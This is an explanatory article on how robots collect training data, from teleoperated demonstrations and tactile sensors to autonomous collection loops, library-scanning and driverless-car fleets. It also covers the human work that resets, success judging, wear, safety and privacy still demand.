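Real recordings can also leave out essential information. The Maniformer team placed a block outside a robot's initial view and trained policies to pick it up with the nearer hand. The operators gave demonstrations in three ways. Some stood in the room and could see the block directly. Others saw only the robot's camera feed but already knew where the block was. In the remaining demonstrations, the operator made the robot lean over and look for the block before choosing a hand. The team tested each policy 30 times.

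| How operators gave demonstrations | Correct hand | Block picked up and placed |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the block directly | 50% | 33% |
| Shared the robot's view but knew the position | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot look first | 100% | 60% |

The robot's initial view did not show which hand was correct. The first two policies could only guess, because they had learned from operators who chose a hand for no reason visible in the recordings. More recordings of the same kind would not have helped. The policy in the last row had learned to look before choosing.

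Peng contrasted accuracy of about 50 percent, when operators saw blocks that the robot could not, with 100 percent, when both shared a view. The middle row shows that a shared view was not enough, because the operators also had to stop relying on what they already knew. The difference in accuracy between the last two rows is far too large to be chance, but the difference in completed tasks, 60 percent instead of 40, could be.

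Recordings also depend on how each robot measures its joints. If two robots use different zero points, the same readings describe different postures. The Maniformer team simulated this by shifting the joint readings in its training data. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations, all shifted in various directions, succeeded at a precise task with test tubes in at most 27 percent of trials. With 25 correct demonstrations and 75 shifted ones, it succeeded in 67 percent, about the same as with 100 correct ones. Developers who pool data from many robots may therefore need only a modest share of it to match their own robot's zero points.

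### Recording touch

Operators use their sense of touch, which cameras don't capture. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, explain that an image can show an object's shape without making clear its mass, its friction or whether anything is touching it. A small push can reveal more than the image does.

Engineers can record some of this with a camera-based tactile sensor, which turns contact into a picture. The robot's fingertip is a soft, clear gel with a thin reflective coating on the outside. A small camera behind the gel looks at the coating, and lights of three colours shine on it from different directions. When an object presses into the gel, the coating takes the object's shape, and its colours change because each patch now faces a different way. If the coating scatters light evenly, the brightness of one colour at a pixel is

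I = ρ n·l,

where ρ is how strongly the patch reflects, n is the direction it faces, and l is the direction and strength of that light. Three colours give three equations, enough to calculate how the patch is tilted. A program then adds up the slopes across the picture to get a height map of the contact.

Dots printed on the gel add information about sideways force. They shift when an object drags on the surface, and some shift earlier than others when the object begins to slip. To convert these movements into newtons, engineers must calibrate each fingertip by pressing it with known forces. Gels wear and stiffen with use, so the same picture may later correspond to a different force.

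Few large datasets contain such signals. One is RH20T, an open dataset that Hao-Shu Fang, now at the University of Maryland, started in 2021. According to Davison, it has more than 110,000 robot sequences covering about 150 tasks, such as plugging in USB cables, wiping blackboards and cutting vegetables. Sensors recorded force, twisting force, sound and touch alongside the video, and each sequence comes with a video of a human demonstration. Fang wants models to learn when contact begins, how it develops, and how to adjust to it.

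Researchers can measure how much touch data help by training the same policy on the same demonstrations with and without the touch readings. In a related test, the Maniformer team compared two ways of controlling a robot steered by an experienced operator. Under position control, the robot follows the commanded path stiffly, while under force control it gives way when it meets resistance. The operator did each task 30 times with each method.

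| Task | Success, force control | Success, position control | Peak force, force control | Peak force, position control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 100% | 100% | 12 N | 11 N |
| Opening a door | 100% | 83% | 35 N | 121 N |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 100% | 80% | 29 N | 94 N |

A controller that responds to force made no difference for stacking blocks but helped with the door and the whiteboard, where the robot has to stay in contact. The team estimates that 18.5 percent of its teleoperation hours involve tasks that clearly need this kind of control, and that another 38.7 percent involve tasks that would benefit from it. A person was watching and making the decisions, so these results apply to the controller and not to what a policy learns. They suggest that the value of touch varies a great deal from task to task.

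### Can video alone teach dexterity?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks argued that humanoid robots won't learn dexterity from video alone. Brooks, a roboticist who spent decades building humanoids at MIT and in industry, was responding in particular to Figure and Tesla. Figure had announced that its robots would learn new skills from everyday first-person video. Tesla had reportedly moved from teleoperation to filming workers, who wore five cameras on helmets and backpacks.

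Both companies hope to repeat what happened with speech, images and text, where models learned directly from huge datasets. Brooks replies that in each case engineers had first put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineers who had worked out what a listener needs. Image networks have a structure inspired by the visual cortex, and language models receive text as tokens. People had already developed ways to store and transmit speech, pictures and writing. They have never done this for touch, so nobody knows which parts of it a robot needs.

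Brooks then argues that touch is essential to dexterity. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles, drops matches, and takes about four times as long, even though she can still see her hands and feel the forces in her muscles. The demonstration involves only one person, and she still lights the match, so it shows that fingertip touch makes the task much faster but not that the task requires it.

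Brooks expects humanoids with even minimal dexterity to take more than ten years to become profitable. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investment.

Robots without touch sensors have since done some delicate work. Allshire and colleagues trained policies that can fold boxes, take credit cards out of wallets and open a lockbox with a key, using pictures from three cameras and the positions of the robot's joints. The joint positions may supply a little information about touch, because a gripper that closes on something stops early. But the policies are far from reliable. In tests of several designs, the best scores were 74 percent for throwing bottles into a bin, 35 percent for loading a dish rack and 2 percent for turning mugs the right way up. Allshire and colleagues did not test whether touch would have improved these scores.

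Generalist AI claims much better results. It trained GEN-1 on half a million hours of data from wearable devices, with no robot data, and then added about an hour of robot data for each task. The model succeeded 99 percent of the time on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones. Its predecessor averaged 64 percent, and a similar model without the training on wearable-device data averaged 19 percent. However, Generalist AI chose these tasks and says that other tasks did not reach this level. It also used reinforcement learning and human guidance, so GEN-1 did not learn from recordings alone. The company's announcement mentions no touch sensors.

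Newer models need fewer examples. Assodigitale's *Generalist AI presenta GEN-1.5, il modello robotico che impara da una dimostrazione* (2026) reports Generalist AI's claim that GEN-1.5 succeeds 59 percent of the time after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, in tests of ten brief actions with objects such as zips, lids and wallets. A little more training raised the success rate to 83 percent. Fox's *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a model Figure released in October 2026 can apply learned skills in unfamiliar homes.

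If the company figures are accurate, robots can learn at least some tasks that need careful handling without recorded touch. That falls short of Brooks's standard of a robot that can do any manual task a person can. The successful tasks may also be ones where sight can substitute for touch. Someone folding a box feels the cardboard give way, and the bending is also visible on camera, but when the thread of a jar lid catches, there may be nothing to see. A policy that copies the person's next movement then lacks the reason for that movement in its data, as did the robot that could not see the block.

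Some in the industry seem to agree that cameras are not enough. Yao told Peng that demand is moving from single cameras towards stereo video, whole-body tracking and touch. Brooks praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's and have touch sensors that record each contact, while the wearer feels some of the force. The recordings include touch as the robot would sense it, but collecting them still requires a person to wear the glove.

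## How does a robot gather training data without a person operating it?

In autonomous collection, a robot gathers data without an operator by repeating a loop of six steps. Suppose a robot arm stands at a table with a sponge and a bowl on it.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Propose | A camera image of the scene | A task, such as "put the sponge in the bowl" |
| 2. Act | The task, the current policy and live sensor readings | A recording of readings and actions |
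| 3. Judge | The recording, or an image of the result | A score, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| 4. Reset | The scene as the attempt left it | A scene from which the next attempt can start |
| 5. Filter | All the scored recordings | The recordings worth training on |
| 6. Retrain | Those recordings, usually with older data | A new policy for step 2 |

The robot goes through the first four steps on every attempt, but the last two may happen only once in several thousand. The policy changes only in step 6. Gao and colleagues explain that a robot can use new sensor readings to correct its next movement without changing the model's parameters. They add that developers need to validate a retrained model before releasing it to robots.

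A person can do any of these steps, and most systems that people call autonomous leave at least one of them to a person.

### Seven arms and a bin

Google researchers automated most of the loop for one task, picking objects out of a bin. In *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), seven robot arms practised on about 1,000 different objects, with four to ten in each bin at a time. Each arm had one camera view of the bin and at most 20 steps per attempt. At each step it could move or turn the gripper, open or close it, or end the attempt.

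The task never changed, so the system didn't need a way to propose new ones. After each attempt, the arm dropped whatever it was holding back into the bin, and a program judged whether the attempt had succeeded by comparing images to see if an object had fallen. The drop also mostly reset the bin for the next attempt, because it left the object in a new position.

An untrained policy would almost never have picked anything up. Kalashnikov and colleagues therefore began with a simple hand-written program that succeeded 15 to 30 percent of the time, and switched to the learned policy once it succeeded 50 percent of the time. Over four months they collected more than 580,000 attempts in about 800 robot-hours. That is about one attempt every five seconds, which seems fast for a robot arm, so the 800 hours may leave out part of the running time.

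The network learned to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Training moved each estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A successful grasp earned 1, and every step before the end cost 0.05. With γ = 0.9, a step that leads to a situation worth 0.8 has a target of −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.67.

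This calculation requires only the arm's observation, its action and the result, regardless of which policy chose the action. The researchers could therefore keep reusing attempts by the hand-written program and older policies. To choose an action, the system scored 64 random candidates, drew 64 more that resembled the best six, and picked one of those.

After learning from the 580,000 attempts, the policy succeeded 87 percent of the time on objects it had not seen in training. Another 28,000 attempts by the latest version of the policy raised this to 96 percent. These attempts probably helped so much because they included mistakes the policy was still making. An earlier method that also labelled its own grasps had reached 78 percent with 900,000 attempts.

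The policy also learned techniques that nobody had demonstrated. It knocked over a ketchup bottle so that the bottle was easier to grasp, and it adjusted its grip when an object began to slip. The arms ran unattended at night and on weekends, although people replaced the objects every four hours during the working day.

### Language models that propose tasks

A bin of objects suits autonomous collection unusually well, but in an office kitchen a robot first has to work out what there is to do. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system that used language models for this step and ran in four office buildings for seven months.

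Each robot drove to a place with objects in it and took a picture. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, described the scene and named five objects. A language model then used this description to propose tasks, following written rules that excluded, for example, tasks involving people, animals or sharp objects and tasks that need two arms. In response to a second request, a language model rejected unsuitable tasks and matched the others to one of three ways of acting: a scripted program for picking things up, teleoperation, or RT-2, a learned policy from Google. The system chose one of the remaining tasks at random.

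| Who or what acted | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | 73,293 | 21% |
| Person, by teleoperation | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% |

The 53 robots attempted over 6,650 different instructions, and one person could supervise three to five robots at once. The learned policy was the only one of the three control methods that could improve with training, but it almost always failed in these unfamiliar rooms, so Ahn and colleagues used it less. People operated the robots in only 4 percent of attempts, but those attempts produced 14 percent of the successes.

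The filter for proposals was also unreliable. In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, 31 were unsafe or impossible, and the language model caught 17 of them. The 14 it missed were all teleoperation tasks, which the operator could refuse.

Ahn and colleagues mainly measured how varied the data were and did only a small test of their value for training. They retrained RT-1, an older policy, on a mixture of its original data and the new data. Its successes at picking up objects from unfamiliar heights rose from 0 to 3 out of 24 attempts, and at wiping from 1 to 3 out of 10. With only the teleoperated part of the new data, it again failed all 24 attempts at picking up. This is slight evidence that the autonomous attempts contributed something, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

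A language model proposes tasks that people have written about, such as wiping a counter. Its proposals can lead a robot to attempt thousands of ordinary activities, but they are unlikely to lead it to try something that nobody has thought of.

### Learning from clumsy attempts

A robot can produce useful data even when it misinterprets its instructions. In *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm at Princeton University played with a few objects for up to eight hours at a time without supervision. A vision-language model used images of the table to generate short instructions for the arm, with deliberately varied verbs and object names. The policy that followed these instructions could usually carry out "pick up the object" but behaved unpredictably when the wording was unusual, so the arm dropped, dragged and knocked things in ways that a careful operator would not.

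The same vision-language model started most resets. It was prompted to check first whether any object had left a square marked with tape. If one had, the next instruction was to move that object towards the centre of the table.

The recordings were used to train a world model, which takes in camera images and a planned sequence of movements and generates video of the result. This training doesn't need a success detector, because the correct answer is the video of what happened next, whether the arm picked up the carrot or missed it.

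Yin and colleagues compared the arm's play with six hours of successful teleoperated demonstrations and with recordings in which an operator played freely. They tested each world model on more than 500 clips of robots at work. The table shows how much the generated video differed from the real video, as measured by a network that approximates human judgements of similarity. Lower scores are better.

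| What happened in the clip | Human demonstrations, 6 hours | Human play, 6 hours | Robot play, 6 hours | Robot play, 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Object slid | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Object slipped | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Object changed shape | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
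| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

A model trained on robot play predicted successes only slightly better than one trained on the same number of hours of demonstrations, but it was clearly better at predicting missed grasps, slips and collisions. Demonstrations contain few failures, and the model trained on them often generated video of a success when the real robot had failed. More hours of play improved predictions in every category except collisions.

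A world model that predicts failures can also partly replace a real robot. Yin and colleagues had 18 policies attempt tasks in video generated by the model and on the real arm, and the two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.88. They then improved policies by reinforcement learning entirely within the generated video, which raised success on the real arm by up to 65 percent in tests of 20 attempts each. When they instead used the world model trained on demonstrations, the policy learned to exploit the model's errors, and success rates on the real arm sometimes fell.

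Much of the play was repetitive. Yin and colleagues considered reducing the repetition by letting the model's uncertainty guide the robot, as in Prabhakar and Murphey's simulations. They found this hard to make reliable on real hardware, because the model has to be updated constantly and its uncertainty can shift in ways that make the robot harder to monitor. They varied the wording of the instructions instead. Their system depended on earlier human work, since the play policy and the world model had both been trained on robot data that included teleoperation.

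### Learning on the job

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has applied the loop to longer tasks, such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, RECAP. The policy first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, and then on demonstrations of the specific task. Next, the robot attempts the task on its own, sometimes while an expert watches and can take over to correct a mistake.

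A 15-minute task involves thousands of movements, and a single verdict at the end doesn't show which of them helped. RECAP therefore trains a second network, the value function V, to look at the cameras and predict how many more steps the robot needs to succeed. V is the negative of this number, and each step earns a reward of −1. The advantage of what the robot did over N steps is

A = −N + V(after) − V(before).

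Suppose V predicts that folding a shirt will take another 100 steps. Ten steps later, it predicts 70. The advantage is −10 − 70 + 100 = 20, because the robot has progressed 20 steps further than expected. If the robot had crumpled the shirt and V now predicted 150 more steps, the advantage would be −60.

The policy then trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with a text label beside each movement that marks its advantage as positive or negative. RECAP labels every human correction as positive. The policy learns what both kinds of movement look like. When the robot goes back to work, the policy's input always includes the positive label, so it produces the kind of movement that went better than expected.

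Amin and colleagues report that this method more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. The researchers also found that expert corrections fixed large mistakes but did little for speed, which the robot improved through its own attempts. A demonstration can't supply what the robot learns from those attempts, because it contains the operator's mistakes and not the robot's.

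RECAP automates the robot's actions, but people chose the tasks and human raters decided whether each test attempt succeeded. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own experience, also lists RECAP's success labels as rater judgements. Other systems in the survey use a learned success detector or have a vision-language model filter the attempts. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), describes a method called LWD that pools the experience of several deployed robots, so one robot's mistake can become training data for all of them.

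### A robot in the library

All of these systems gathered data to improve robots. Researchers at Stanford University tested whether a robot's data could also improve a general model trained mostly on web data. *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (Grannen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes their robot, Scanford, which spent two weeks taking inventory in the university's East Asia Library.

Most of the books there are in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, and many have faded, damaged or partly hidden spines. A full inventory takes five librarians about nine months, so the library does one only every 10 to 15 years. Anyone in the aisle can read a spine, but the web has few pictures of worn East Asian books on crowded shelves, which makes this an example of the recording limit.

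Scanford is a robot arm on a wheeled base with a camera at its wrist. It collected data without touching anything, so nothing had to be reset. At each stop, the arm moved through a set of programmed heights and photographed every shelf. The base then advanced 30 centimetres, about half the width of a picture, so that neighbouring pictures overlapped. The robot stayed in the middle of the aisle by detecting the shelves on both sides with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

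The labels came from a combination of a model and the library's catalogue:

1. The catalogue supplied a list of the books that belonged in that part of the library.
2. Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available vision-language model, received the picture and the list, and wrote down the titles and call numbers from left to right.
3. A program compared each answer with the catalogue. It checked that the text closely matched real entries and that neighbouring books were in the right order.
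4. The program discarded any picture whose labels did not match well enough.

The catalogue was not enough to label the pictures because some books were on loan or in storage, and the model made too many mistakes on its own. Of 8,232 pictures, 5,019 (61 percent) passed the check.

If Dₜ is all the data that has passed by round t, and M₀ is the original model, each round computes

Dₜ = Dₜ₋₁ ∪ filter(new pictures),

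Mₜ = finetune(M₀, Dₜ).

The new model then labels the next batch of pictures. Each round of training starts again from M₀ rather than from the previous round's model. Physical Intelligence does the same with RECAP because this helps prevent drift over several rounds. The catalogue adds an outside check, which Li and colleagues' self-judging model lacked.

| Test | Images | Before | After | Gemini, for comparison |
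|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying books on these shelves | 71 | 32.4% | 71.8% | 43.7% |
| Reading difficult English text | 644 | 24.8% | 46.6% | 30.7% |
| Reading difficult Chinese text | 500 | 30.8% | 38.0% | 3.4% |

The book test was small. Its percentages match 23 and 51 correct images out of 71, which would put the final score between about 61 and 82 percent. The uncertainty is probably larger, since all the images came from ten shelves. Even so, a gain of 28 images is much too large to be chance.

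The other two tests used public collections of blurred, curved, vertical or partly hidden text from outside the library. The gains on these tests are the best evidence that the robot's data taught the model something general. English improved three times as much as Chinese, which is odd given the books on the shelves. But every spine label carries a call number in Latin letters and digits, which would have given the model practice with small, worn print. The model may also have learned to answer in a form that the tests accept, and Grannen and colleagues do not separate these explanations.

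The gains levelled off after about an hour and a half of data, or 1,352 images, so the remaining 3,667 added little. The first few hundred shelves may have contained most of the useful variation. The filter may also have limited the gains, because it kept only images that the model could already read well enough to match to the catalogue, and so it probably discarded the hardest-to-read spines most often.

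Scanford was moderately useful for taking inventory. The robot scanned 2,103 shelves in ten four-hour days, work that the librarians estimated would have taken them 18.7 hours. It needed human help 26 times, for under five minutes each time, or at most about two hours in total. Twelve of those times were on one day when the shelves were unusually low, which probably confused the lidar. These figures exclude the time the researchers spent building and programming the robot.

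Scanford can fill a gap in web data with almost no labelling by hand. But people had already catalogued every book, and the filter accepted only answers that matched the catalogue. If the robot had found a book that no librarian had recorded, the program would have discarded the picture as an error. To learn something people don't know, a robot needs another way to confirm a surprising reading, such as a second sensor.

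### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis are probably the largest deployment of robots that gather data as they work. They also carry sensors that measure things human drivers can only estimate. A lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 400 billionths of a second has travelled to an object and back, so the object is

(3 × 10⁸ metres per second × 400 × 10⁻⁹ seconds) / 2 = 60 metres away.

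Many thousands of pulses give a three-dimensional outline of the street, day or night. Radar gives a coarser picture but works better in fog and rain, and it measures speed directly. An approaching object raises the echo's frequency by 2vf/c, where v is the object's speed, f the radar's frequency and c the speed of light. For a typical car radar at 77 billion hertz, a vehicle approaching at 15 metres per second shifts the echo by about 7,700 hertz. Neither sensor detects the colour of a traffic light, so the cars also need cameras.

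Human drivers supplied the first data for self-driving cars. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, kept trained drivers in its cars for years before it sent any out with nobody in the driver's seat. At first they drove while the sensors recorded, and later they sat ready to take over from the software. Their driving provided demonstrations for imitation learning, and each takeover marked a situation that the software might not have handled. Tesla collects much of its data from cars that its customers drive.

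Much of the labelling needs no person. If a car's software has to predict whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb, the next few seconds of the recording show what the pedestrian did. Lidar can also provide distance labels for camera images, just as camera images provided labels for the radio echoes in RF-Pose. People still have to label some things, such as the meaning of a police officer's gesture.

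Cars produce far more data than a company can use. A two-megapixel camera that records three bytes per pixel at ten frames per second produces 60 megabytes per second, or about 216 gigabytes per hour before compression, and a driverless car has many cameras. Developers therefore keep only selected moments, such as hard braking, a human taking control, or a disagreement between two sensors. They mostly keep their exact selection rules private.

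This selection makes rare events overrepresented in the data. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 runs into the road, and a company keeps all of those recordings but only 1 percent of the ordinary ones. It keeps one recording of a runner for every 100 of other pedestrians, so runners seem about 100 times as common as they are. A model trained on these recordings without a correction would brake for people who were only waiting to cross.

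An empty driverless taxi at four in the morning may record streets that nobody else is watching, so the fleet gets somewhat past the reach limit as well as the sense limit. But a car has much less freedom to experiment than a robot arm at a table. PlayWorld's robot could knock a carrot off a bowl hundreds of times to learn what happens, but a taxi can't cut in front of a lorry to learn how quickly it brakes. Developers mostly study such cases in simulation, where the lorry's reaction is a prediction based on how drivers behaved in the recordings.

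## Why does unattended robot data collection still need so much human work?

Unlike a driverless taxi, which can start its next trip where the last one ended, a robot arm that folds a sock has to unfold it before it can practise again, and something has to judge whether the fold was any good. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) examined how much human work these steps take and how much the resulting data help. Their study at Stanford University covered seven tasks, over 100 hours of autonomous collection and more than 10,000 test attempts on real robots. Data the robots collected themselves typically raised success rates by around 10 percentage points, often less than a few more human demonstrations did.

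Researchers tested a simple version of the collection loop. It starts with a policy trained on demonstrations, keeps only the robot's successes, and trains a new policy from scratch on an equal mix of demonstrations and successes.

| Task | Few demonstrations | With a small batch of robot successes | With a large batch of robot successes | With more demonstrations instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang tape on a hook (real robot) | 44% | 55% | 46% | 80% |
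| Put a nut on a peg (real robot) | 44% | 58% | 64% | 53% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 15.5% | 22% | 16% | 44.5% |
| Put a soup can in a basket | 16.5% | 33.5% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Put a book in a caddy | 40.5% | 30.5% | 33% | 51.5% |
| Stack bowls on a plate | 50.5% | 59.5% | 54% | 83% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 58% | 80% | 82.5% | 79% |
| Average | 38% | 48% | 49% | 64% |

The last five tasks ran in simulation. For the tape, 30 extra demonstrations raised success from 44 to 80 percent, while 320 of the robot's own successful attempts raised it only to 46 percent. But with the mug and the real nut, the robot's data did at least as well as the extra demonstrations. Each real-robot figure comes from 100 attempts, so chance alone could shift it by about ten points.

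One reason for the small gains is that most of a robot's successes come from situations it already handles well. Suppose a policy succeeds 80 percent of the time when the tape starts on the left of the table and 10 percent when it starts on the right. After 100 attempts on each side, 80 of the 90 successes come from the left, where the policy needs less help. Mirchandani and colleagues found that human demonstrations helped most when they began near places where the robot had failed, but that the robot's own successes near those places helped no more than its other successes.

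Repeating the loop sometimes worked much better. With only two demonstrations of the soup can task, three rounds raised success from 16.5 to 78 percent, compared with 54.5 percent from five demonstrations. But on both real tasks, success rose in the first round and fell in the second.

The robot's data were also more useful when they included something the demonstrations lacked, but this meant more work to set up the scene. When Mirchandani and colleagues gave the robot a roll of tape in a different colour, its policy succeeded 27 percent of the time. Adding 50 of its successes with that roll to the training data raised the figure to 51 percent.

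### Judging a folded sock

Mirchandani and colleagues wanted to study a useful household job and first considered laundry. They narrowed the task to folding one sock in half because clothes vary so much. Even then, a policy trained on 250 demonstrations succeeded only about 30 percent of the time.

The researchers also could not find a reliable success detector. Rules based on the sock's shape and area were wrong about 20 percent of the time. They then trained a network on 200 demonstrations and about 700 hand-labelled attempts, but it was still wrong on 10 to 20 percent of new examples. Even people found some attempts hard to label. For example, the robot often folded the sock twice into a Z, which is difficult to recognise without measuring depth.

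Such errors matter most when a policy is weak. Suppose a detector is wrong about 15 percent of successes and 15 percent of failures. Out of 100 attempts by a policy that succeeds 30 percent of the time, it accepts

30 × 0.85 = 25.5 successes and 70 × 0.15 = 10.5 failures.

About 29 percent of the accepted recordings would then show a badly folded sock. If the policy succeeded 90 percent of the time, only about 2 percent would.

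A shorter, stiffer sock and a table with more friction did not solve the problem, so the researchers switched to hanging an oven mitt on a hook. A program could check the colour of a few pixels at the hook and judge almost perfectly whether the mitt was hanging there.

### A mitt that changes and gets lost

With the mitt, an unchanged policy succeeded less and less often over the course of 600 attempts. The success rate recovered after the mitt was left alone for several hours. Mirchandani and colleagues think that constant handling gradually deformed the cloth. Such changes make policies hard to compare, because one tested in the afternoon could look worse than an equally good one tested in the morning.

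About once in 100 attempts, the mitt also got stuck under the hook or fell out of the robot's reach. The researchers tied a string to it so that the robot could pull it back. This worked, but someone had to think of the string and install it, and a string would be little help if the robot dropped a glass.

The researchers gave up on cloth and used rigid objects for the main comparison. The two real-robot tasks in the table therefore suit autonomous collection, but the data the robot collected still added little in one of them.

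Unattended collection can fail even with an object as simple as a rigid cube. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) describe a small home-built arm that alternates between two policies in a loop, one that puts a cube in a tray and another that returns it to the table. The first policy worked when they started it by hand but failed five times out of five in the loop. Every demonstration had begun from the same arm position, whereas each attempt in the loop began wherever the last one had ended. They fixed this by returning the arm to its starting position between attempts. The policy still succeeded in only 28 of 47 attempts in the loop, compared with 10 out of 10 when they placed the cube themselves.

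### One call for help a minute

A reset that fails once in 100 attempts may seem reliable, but a large fleet makes a lot of attempts. If 100 arms each make one attempt a minute, the number of calls for help is

100 arms × 1 attempt per minute × 0.01 failures per attempt = 1 call per minute.

If each call takes five minutes, about five people will be busy all the time. For the whole fleet to need only one call per eight-hour shift, resets could fail no more than once in 48,000 attempts.

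The library robot Scanford needed help at a similar rate, although it had no scene to reset. People helped it 26 times in 40 hours, or about once every 92 minutes, for less than five minutes each time. At that rate, 100 robots would need help about every 55 seconds. Grannen and colleagues explain that people mainly had to return the robot to the middle of the aisle when it drifted.

Averages also understate how many people a fleet needs, because failures can cluster. Twelve of the 26 cases happened on the day with unusually low shelves, at a rate of one every 20 minutes. If a hundred robots faced such shelves on the same day, together they would call for help every 12 seconds and keep up to 25 people busy.

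Developers can organise this work more efficiently. *HELP* (2026) divides it between a floor operator, who watches several robots and resets their scenes, and a teleoperator, who takes control remotely through a virtual reality headset and so no longer has to walk between robots. But someone still has to stay alert, and *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) argues that fatigue and cost limit how long robots can train this way.

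Failed attempts use up robot time even when nobody has to step in. Telrandhe and Sharma compared two rules over 51 minutes of robot time. Under the first, the arm kept trying as long as the cube was in reach, and it spent 27 percent of its working time on failed attempts. Under the second, the arm also called for help after two failures in a row, and the figure was 36 percent. The difference could be chance, since there was so little data.

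There was little sign that two failures meant the robot was stuck, which would be a good reason to stop. After a failed attempt to place the cube, the next attempt succeeded 8 times out of 13, about as often as usual. Most of the extra human time under this rule came from cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach. As with the mitt, people were needed mainly when the robot could not undo what it had done.

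### Wear, safety and privacy

Every attempt also wears out the robot a little. Telrandhe and Sharma estimate this by adding up how far each joint turns:

d = Σₜ Σⱼ |qⱼ(t) − qⱼ(t−1)|,

where qⱼ(t) is the angle of joint j at time t. The measure is only a rough guide, because a joint wears faster under a heavy load. But the number of movements adds up quickly. If a gripper lasts for a million attempts, an arm that makes one attempt a minute around the clock will wear it out in just under two years. A fleet of 100 arms would need a new gripper about once a week.

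Repairs can also affect the data. According to *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, robots with different maintenance histories may produce subtly different recordings, and managing spare parts, calibration and on-site supervision becomes more complex as a fleet grows.

Safety is another reason to keep people nearby. AutoRT's filter rejected only 17 of 31 unsafe or impossible proposals and left the rest for human operators to refuse. If learned policies take over the operators' work, nothing will stop the proposals the filter misses unless developers add another check. Some new systems keep a person in reserve for this reason. For example, *UniIntervene++* (2026) automates many of the corrections for a single robot arm as it learns tasks such as USB insertion and towel folding, but a person can still override it. Gao and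 colleagues note that reducing human assistance may lower costs but can make a robot less safe if it does not get help when it needs it.

Recording in homes puts people's privacy at risk. Understanding AI reports that some companies hire people to operate robots in private homes. These robots may record medicines, letters and visitors who never agreed to appear in training data. Human assistance adds to the risk because a remote helper has to look through the robot's cameras. Sensors unlike human senses could increase it further. RF-Pose could use radio to track people through a wall, which a camera cannot do, and could often identify people it had trained on.

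### Useful robots first

Companies could more easily afford all this if robots earned money while they collected data. But Deepak Pathak, the chief executive of Skild, told Understanding AI that companies face a "chicken-and-egg problem". A robot has to do some useful work before its deployment can produce good data, but training it to do that work probably takes a lot of data. Companies therefore need a way to collect data at scale before they can deploy robots commercially.

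The same problem arises within a single task. A policy that succeeds with probability p needs an average of 1/p attempts for each success. RT-2 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time in AutoRT's offices, which works out to about 21 attempts per success, most of which leave a scene that may need tidying. A policy that succeeded 80 percent of the time would need only 1.25 attempts per success.

Companies can get around this by starting with one narrow job, as Goldberg suggests, or with data from simulators and handheld grippers. All of these approaches still require human work, but at an earlier stage.

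### Undoing the task

Automatic resets would remove much of the remaining human work, and some already exist. Telrandhe and Sharma cite an earlier experiment in which a robot hand trained for over 60 hours without human resets, because completing one task set up the scene for another. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes Robot-Trains-Robot, a system in which one robot resets the scene and provides safety support while a humanoid learns. People still have to find a suitable set of tasks or set up a second robot for these methods to work.

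*RADAR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general method. A vision-language model looks at the scene and simultaneously plans a task and how to undo it, last step first. If the robot pushes a yellow block into a white area and then stacks a red block, it resets the scene by putting the red block back on the table and then pushing the yellow one out. The model matches each step to one of a few human demonstrations, and a separate policy carries it out. If the reset fails, the system treats the new arrangement as the start of another task.

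In simulation, RADAR succeeded in 7 to 10 out of 10 attempts at each of seven short tasks, and in 8, 4 and 9 out of 10 attempts at three longer ones. But the simulator restored the scene between attempts, so these figures do not measure how well the reversed plans work as resets. For tests on a real arm, the researchers give examples of successful actions, such as folding a towel, but no success rates.

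Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fully reliable resets remain an open problem. If the task and its reset each succeed 90 percent of the time, both succeed in

0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of cycles,

and the robot gets through ten cycles in a row only about 12 percent of the time. Planning a new task can deal with a block in the wrong place, but not with one on the floor. Some tasks also have no reverse, such as cutting a cable. Wang and colleagues have not yet trained a policy on RADAR's data either, so their results leave the 2024 finding standing.

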